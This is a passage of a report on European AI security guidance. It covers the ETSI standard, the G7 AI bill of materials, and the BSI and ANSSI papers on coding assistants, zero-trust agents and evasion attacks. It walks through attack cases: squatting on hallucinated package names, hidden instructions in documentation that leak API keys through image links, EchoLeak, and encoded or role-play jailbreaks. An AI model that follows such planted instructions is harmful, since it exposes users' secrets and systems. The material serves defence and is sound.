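The government had planned from the start to take the code to ETSI, one of the three official European standards organisations. ETSI first published it as a technical specification, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), in April 2025. ETSI (2026) then announced a full European standard, EN 304 223, on 14 January 2026. The standard keeps the code's 13 principles and five stages. Its text, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026), cites the 2023 guidelines and one of the BSI's papers on attacks against AI. It also refers to a companion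 specification, TS 104 216, on how to assess whether a system conforms.

It therefore took about two years to get from general advice to a standard with an assessment method. The standard does not require anyone to use that method, but a customer can now write EN 304 223 into a contract and ask for evidence, which would have been hard with the guidelines.

### The risk analysis of February 2025

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, led the next joint paper, *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), for the AI Action Summit in Paris. The BSI and agencies from 17 other countries co-signed it. No US agency signed it, although CISA had helped lead the 2023 guidelines that the paper builds on.

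It describes five risks. Attackers can break into the computers that host an AI system, or compromise a supplier, such as the maintainers of a software library. They can use the AI system to get into other systems, for example by indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that a language model reads. They can also poison the training data. Finally, even without an attack, staff may come to rely on the system so heavily that they no longer notice its errors or cannot do the work without it.

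The advice from these scenarios is that an organisation should map its AI supply chain, keep only the connections to other systems that it needs, and match the system's autonomy to the risk, with a person approving actions where necessary. A checklist adds that the organisation should be able to carry on without the AI. The housing company in the invented case would keep a telephone line and a member of staff who can book a plumber.

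Much of this work falls to the customer, whom the 2023 guidelines described as poorly placed to judge AI risks. The two positions are compatible, because only the housing company knows how much damage a wrong booking could do in its buildings. But the checklist also has customers look into their suppliers' reputation, finances and security standards, and a small company could struggle to get answers. The signatories left verification to others and urged policymakers to support developing security evaluation and certification based on shared standards.

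### An ingredients list for AI

The BSI went beyond co-signing in its work with the G7 countries, leading a project with Italy's cybersecurity agency, ACN, on a software bill of materials (SBOM) for AI. An ordinary SBOM is a machine-readable list of the components in a software product. When researchers find a flaw in a component, a company can search its SBOMs to see which of its products contain that component. NCSC and CISA had recommended SBOMs in 2023 as one way to document models and data, but they did not specify what an SBOM for an AI system should contain.

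The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* set out the concept in June 2025. In May 2026 the group followed it with a list of "minimum elements", the information an SBOM for AI should include. *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), from the French agency ANSSI, credits ACN and the BSI with negotiating the elements. They fall into seven clusters, shown here with an invented entry for the repair assistant.

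| Cluster | Number of elements | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata (about the list itself) | 10 | Author: the software firm |
| System level properties | 9 | Data flow: tenant's e-mail → model → plumber's booking system |
| Models | 13 | Description: further training of open model M, version 2 |
| Dataset properties | 10 | Provenance: 40,000 e-mails from two housing companies |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software: the libraries that run the model |
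| Security properties | 4 | Controls: filter for hidden instructions in e-mails |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security metric: result of a robustness test |

The "Models" entry shows what the new list adds. Suppose researchers discover that someone poisoned version 2 of model M before its release. The assistant has a different name and hash because the firm's own training changed the weights, but the housing company can still find the problem by searching its lists for M.

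An ordinary SBOM would probably not have helped. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the BSI co-authored, covers a component's name, version, producer, hash, licence and relationships to other components. A careful author could record the link to M there, but the elements do not include how a model was trained or where its data came from. CISA and its partners treated such additions for AI as out of scope and referred readers to the G7 list.

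The G7 group considered adding an element to its list for a system's autonomy, which would help a company judge how much damage a compromised system could do. It left this out because countries may deal with autonomy differently, for instance through safety rules. The repair assistant's entry would show a connection to the booking system but would not have to show whether a person approves the bookings. Plattner, the BSI's president, wants rules for AI agents to be based partly on what each agent may do, but the list that her agency co-led has no dedicated element for that information.

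Experts welcomed the list with reservations. In CyberScoop's *Major world economies spell out key elements of AI ‘ingredients list’*, Dmitry Raidman of the security company Cybeats estimated that it covers 80 to 90% of what is needed, but said it deals poorly with what happens while a system is running. Daniel Bardenstein of Manifest Cyber wondered how easily organisations could put it into practice. Both men have built tools that generate such lists, so they know the practical problems and stand to gain from demand for the tools.

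Allan Friedman, who worked on SBOMs for the US government, objected to the word "minimum" because the group states that none of the elements is mandatory. In *Driving AI Transparency*, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) argue that elements such as "security controls" are so open-ended that two companies could fill them in quite differently, which would make the lists hard for software to compare. They also fault the group for drafting without the broad input from industry and researchers that had helped ordinary SBOMs spread. They propose starting with a smaller set of information that companies can supply consistently today.

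This is a strong objection, because an SBOM is useful only if a machine can search it. The G7 group itself warns that such a list does not improve security unless companies connect it to other tools, such as vulnerability scanners.

The two kinds of list also differ in legal status. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of digital products to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document much of what the G7 list covers, including training data and its origin, but not as an SBOM. In *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis expects the voluntary list to gain force anyway through contracts, procurement rules and insurers' questionnaires. The firm's account of US rules on connected cars shows that this is not certain. The Commerce Department first proposed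 that manufacturers file an SBOM or a hardware equivalent every year. After companies objected that the information was sensitive, it instead required them to keep evidence of their supply chain checks and produce it on request.

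## What do the BSI and France's ANSSI advise on AI coding assistants and language models?

The 2023 guidelines are for companies that provide AI systems, but the BSI and ANSSI have also published two non-binding papers for organisations that use them. The first, from October 2024, covers AI coding assistants. The second, from August 2025, sets out design principles for systems built on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating models behind those assistants.

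### What the coding paper covers

A coding assistant writes program code from a description or from code a developer has already typed. Developers often use one through a plug-in in their editor. BSI and ANSSI's *AI Coding Assistants* (2024) covers LLM-based assistants in professional software development, but not licensing problems or "no-code" tools. According to ANSSI (2024), the paper focuses particularly on shared services that developers reach over the internet.

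The agencies say the assistants can write routine code, find errors, propose tests, explain unfamiliar code and draft documentation. The assistants could also help companies whose Cobol experts have left by translating old programs, but the models of 2024 still made too many mistakes.

BSI and ANSSI were less convinced that assistants make developers faster. In one provider's survey, developers felt more productive the more suggestions they accepted, but this doesn't show that they finished sooner, and the provider had an interest in the result. Another study found no significant time saving, although participants preferred the assistant to ordinary autocomplete, partly because it spared them tedious online searches. The agencies therefore called for a comprehensive, independent study.

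### Leaks, misplaced trust and insecure code

Code that a developer pastes into a cloud assistant may end up in the provider's training data, depending on the contract. The code may contain API keys, which give programs access to other services, or details of the company's network. BSI and ANSSI advise companies to forbid the use of private accounts for business code and to provide company accounts with clear rules. A company can also run an open-source model on its own machines. Providing an approved tool matters as much as the ban, because developers without one may use an assistant in secret.

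Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. LLMs increase this risk because their wrong answers sound as convincing as their right ones. The agencies cite research in which many developers considered assistants secure even though their code regularly contained vulnerabilities. Some developers bypassed security rules to use them. The main remedy is to train staff to question the answers. Teams can also jointly review generated code and the prompts behind it. Programmers should remain able to work without the assistant, for instance after an incident.

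The agencies cited two studies to show how often that trust was misplaced. Kabir and colleagues (2024), at Purdue University, compared ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with answers from the forum Stack Overflow and found that half of ChatGPT's answers were wrong. Pearce and colleagues (2022), at New York University, analysed programs written with GitHub Copilot and found security vulnerabilities in about 40% of them.

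When Copilot offered several suggestions, about 39% of its top ones were insecure. Assistants rank suggestions by estimated correctness, so the ranking did almost nothing for security, but inexperienced users often trust the first suggestion.

These figures describe models from 2024 or earlier and depend on the tasks that the researchers chose, so a company cannot use them to estimate how much of its code is insecure today. One cause of the errors may still affect newer models. Assistants learn from public code, including old programs with outdated security. BSI and ANSSI give the example of passwords protected with MD5 or a single round of SHA-256. Computers calculate both so quickly that someone who steals a password database can try enormous numbers of guesses.

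The main countermeasure is for developers to review and understand generated code, with help from automatic tests and vulnerability scanners. The agencies also suggest marking assistant-written code so that security testers and outside auditors know where to look.

### How an invented package becomes an attack

Programmers rarely write everything themselves. They install packages, ready-made pieces of code that anyone can publish in a public registry. An assistant sometimes recommends a package that does not exist, which researchers call a package hallucination. At first this only causes an error message when the developer tries to install it. It becomes dangerous once someone claims the name, as in this invented case:

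1. An attacker asks a popular assistant for help with many everyday tasks and notes which packages it makes up. One is "bankcsv-tools", for reading bank statements.
2. The attacker publishes a package under that name. It reads bank statements correctly but also contains malicious code.
3. A developer at an accounting firm asks the assistant for similar help and gets the same recommendation.
4. The developer installs the package, which now exists. The malicious code runs on the developer's computer and copies the passwords stored there.
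5. The firm builds the package into its own product and passes the malicious code on to its customers.

The attack works only if the assistant makes up the same name again for someone else. The attacker doesn't have to break into the assistant or the accounting firm.

Spracklen and colleagues (2024) had 16 models generate 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript to measure how often models make up packages. The samples referred to packages 2.23 million times, and 19.7% of these references, or about 439,000, were to packages that did not exist. The rate varied greatly with the model, the programming language and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is, so the average is a poor guide to any one assistant. It too describes models from 2024 or earlier.

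The BSI and ANSSI recommend checking when an unknown package was created, how many people use it and whether its developers are active. These checks would expose a new package, but an attacker could publish one early and wait. A list of approved packages protects better because it doesn't depend on a developer's judgement under time pressure, though it slows down anyone who needs a package that isn't on it. The agencies also suggest isolating the development environment to limit the damage, and keeping a software bill of materials (SBOM) so that the company can trace the package afterwards.

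### How hidden instructions reach a developer

Coding assistants are also vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, because they read text written by outsiders. The BSI's *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2023) called this an "intrinsic vulnerability" of language models built into other applications. An LLM receives its instructions and the data it works on as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart.

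Suppose an attacker writes an instruction into the documentation of a real software package. A developer asks the assistant how to use the package, and the plug-in adds the documentation to the prompt, possibly without showing the developer. The model then follows the attacker's instruction and suggests a harmful command. A careful developer might notice the command and refuse to run it.

Reviewing the model's answer does not prevent another version of the attack. In this version, the hidden instruction tells the model to display an image from the attacker's server and to put an API key from the developer's files into the image's web address. The editor sends the key to the attacker when it loads the image, before the developer sees the answer.

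BSI and ANSSI therefore hold providers particularly responsible for preventing these attacks. A provider can restrict images to trusted sources, show which files may enter the prompt and let users exclude folders. Customers should ask what their provider has done and keep keys out of prompts where possible. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, later found weaknesses that it expects to exist in many editors, models and coding assistants.

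The paper gives less attention to two other risks. Attackers can poison an assistant by publishing insecure code where its makers collect training data, and customers can do little about this beyond reviewing code and recording which assistants they use. Some assistants have extensions that act on a developer's behalf and may read internal logs or e-mails. The agencies advise companies to limit these extensions and examine how they interact with other systems.

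### Who checks the extra code?

The BSI and ANSSI advise managers to carry out a systematic risk analysis before introducing an assistant, including how the company protects its keys. Staff need training and clear rules on which tools they may use, with which data and for what purpose. The agencies also recommend a trial phase with measurable goals, in which managers track figures such as the amount of new code and the security team's workload.

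AI assistants may produce code faster than people can check it. Suppose a company's developers write 4,000 lines a week and its security team can review 5,000. An assistant raises the developers' output by half, to 6,000 lines. After ten weeks, 10,000 lines are waiting, which is two weeks of work for the reviewers. If the company releases that code unreviewed, some of its added speed may come from skipping checks. BSI and ANSSI therefore want security and quality teams to grow with the developers' output or use AI to become similarly productive.

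The agencies advise that individual developers should generally check and "reproduce" generated code. This probably means being able to follow it, since the paper elsewhere uses the phrase "reviewed and understood". The agencies had in mind assistants that offer a few suggestions for the developer to choose from, but an AI agent can edit dozens of files and run the tests before anyone looks at the result. If the agent takes ten minutes to write a change that a developer needs two hours to understand, the review uses up much of the time saved.

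A company could accept the slower pace, or it could fully review only code where mistakes could do serious harm, such as logins and payments, and rely on automated checks for the rest. The second option is a loose reading of the 2024 advice, although the word "generally" allows some exceptions. The paper also mentions chatbots that criticise generated code. These could do part of the review, but one trained on the same public code as the coding assistant might miss the same errors.

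Other guidance from the period also leaves out agents. In France, a working group at the cybersecurity centre Campus Cyber turned ANSSI's 2024 recommendations on generative AI into practical measures, but explicitly excluded agents.

### Zero trust for language models

The agencies' next joint paper, *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust*, deals directly with agents. Its subtitle refers to a foundation for secure "agentic" systems, and ANSSI's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* page dates it to 11 August 2025. Under zero trust, a system trusts no user or component by default and gives each only the access it needs. In this paper, the language model is one of the components that the rest of the system should not trust.

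EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft's assistant Copilot, shows why. The company Aim Security published details of it on 11 June 2025. According to the German consultancy Secorvo, opening an e-mail with a hidden prompt was enough to give Copilot instructions. The flaw had existed since early 2025 and had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft fixed it on the day Aim Security published the details.

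Universidad de los Andes' *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust*, an entry in the Colombian university's collection of AI policies, lists six principles for the application around the model and does not prescribe particular technologies. The principles could apply, for example, to a hypothetical agent that reads a purchasing department's e-mails, files the invoices and drafts replies. Such an agent might receive an e-mail with an instruction, in white text on a white background, to send the latest supplier contracts to a given address.

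The first principle is **authentication and authorisation**. The agent has its own account, which can open the purchasing mailbox and the invoice folder but not the contracts. Even if the model follows the instruction, the agent cannot fetch the contracts.

**Input and output restrictions** apply before and after the model runs. One filter removes invisible text from incoming e-mails, and another blocks replies to any address not on the supplier list.

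**Sandboxing** means running a program in an isolated environment. The agent opens attachments on a virtual machine without internet access, so a malicious file cannot reach the company's other computers.

Under **monitoring, reporting and controlling**, the system records each action and the e-mail that led to it. An attempt to open the contracts folder raises an alarm, and an employee must approve every payment.

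**Threat intelligence** means keeping up with new attacks. For example, after reading about EchoLeak, a security team might send its agent similar e-mails to see how it reacts.

The last principle is **awareness**. Purchasing staff learn that a hidden instruction can also distort the agent's summaries. If a summary mentions a supplier's new bank account, they phone the supplier before paying.

The first principle gives the strongest protection in this example because it works even when the model has been manipulated. However, an agent that cannot open contracts cannot check an invoice against the agreed terms. The company could give the agent read access to one supplier's contract at a time, which would limit a leak to that supplier.

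ANSSI's page on *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026) summarises the advice as limiting access rights, making decisions transparent and keeping critical ones under human supervision. Requiring approval only for critical decisions, such as payments, gives employees time to check each one. If they had to approve 300 harmless actions a day, they would probably stop reading them, which is another case of automation bias.

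*Internationale Kooperationen bei KI zur Bewältigung gemeinsamer Aufgaben*, a November 2025 presentation for the BSI (Kühn, 2025), summarised the paper's message: blind trust in an LLM's output is dangerous, and fully autonomous operation without human oversight is not advisable.

### The guide to evasion attacks

In the same month, the BSI published *Evasion Attacks on LLMs – Countermeasures in Practice* without ANSSI. It is for developers and IT managers in companies and public authorities that run a pre-trained model. Paganini (2025), in *Germany’s BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs*, reports that the BSI publication contains a checklist and worked use cases. The publication is more technically detailed than the six principles.

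*BSI*, a blog post by Hussain for the cloud company ayedo, divides evasion attacks on LLMs into those in readable language and those in text that looks meaningless to people. The first group includes role play and slow persuasion over several messages. The second includes encoded instructions and strings of characters calculated to disrupt the model. Attackers can also hide instructions in a file's metadata or in a ZIP archive. A filter that looks for suspicious sentences would miss many of these attacks.

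The BSI suggests starting with three basic measures. "Structured prompts" use markers to separate the operator's instructions from outside text. "Labels and reasoning" show which data the LLM generated and what its decisions are based on. "Model action privilege minimization" restricts the model to the actions it needs for its task. Further measures include filters, extra training to resist attacks and a plan for responding to incidents.

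The guide also recommends secure design patterns. In the "dual LLM" pattern, the purchasing agent would use two models. The first reads the e-mail but cannot use tools. It fills in fixed fields, such as the invoice number and amount, and ordinary software checks their format. The second model can use tools but receives only those fields. A hidden instruction could still falsify the amount, but it could not tell the second model to send a contract.

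In the "plan-then-execute" pattern, the agent decides on its steps before it opens the e-mail, and the software blocks any others. The attacker can no longer add a step but can still manipulate the text of a planned reply. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025) applies such patterns to ten kinds of agent, from simple operating-system assistants to software engineering agents. The patterns are meant to provide meaningful protection while keeping the agents useful.

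None of these measures is a complete defence. The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats* quotes the BSI's warning that there is "no single bullet proof solution". It also describes how Google's Gemini leaked data after processing a manipulated calendar entry, and how hidden instructions in an e-mail compromised ChatGPT's Deep Research function.

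The BSI therefore recommends several layers of defence, but their strength is easy to overestimate. If an input filter misses 10% of attacks, an output filter misses 20%, and the two fail independently, only 2% of attacks get past both. But attackers can keep trying, and once they find a wording that passes both filters, they can reuse it. Limits on what the agent may do still hold in that case, which is a good reason to put them in place first.

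The evidence behind the guide is also limited. According to Deutscher Präventionstag's *Evasion Attacks on LLMs* (2026), the BSI compiled the countermeasures from public sources and checked that existing tools or software libraries already contain them. This check shows that companies can obtain the countermeasures, but it doesn't measure how many attacks they stop. The BSI expects the attacks to keep changing and tells readers to follow the research, which is a lot of work for a small company.

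The security expert Bruce Schneier is more critical. "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks," he wrote in a blog post quoted in Linux Pro Magazine's *Security for LLM Agents*. He thinks most developers are pretending that the problem does not exist. The BSI agrees that no defence is complete, but treats the remaining risk as something an organisation can assess and accept. Accepting the risk is reasonable for an agent that files invoices and cannot send anything, but much harder to defend for one that reads e-mails from strangers, has access to confidential files and can send messages without approval.
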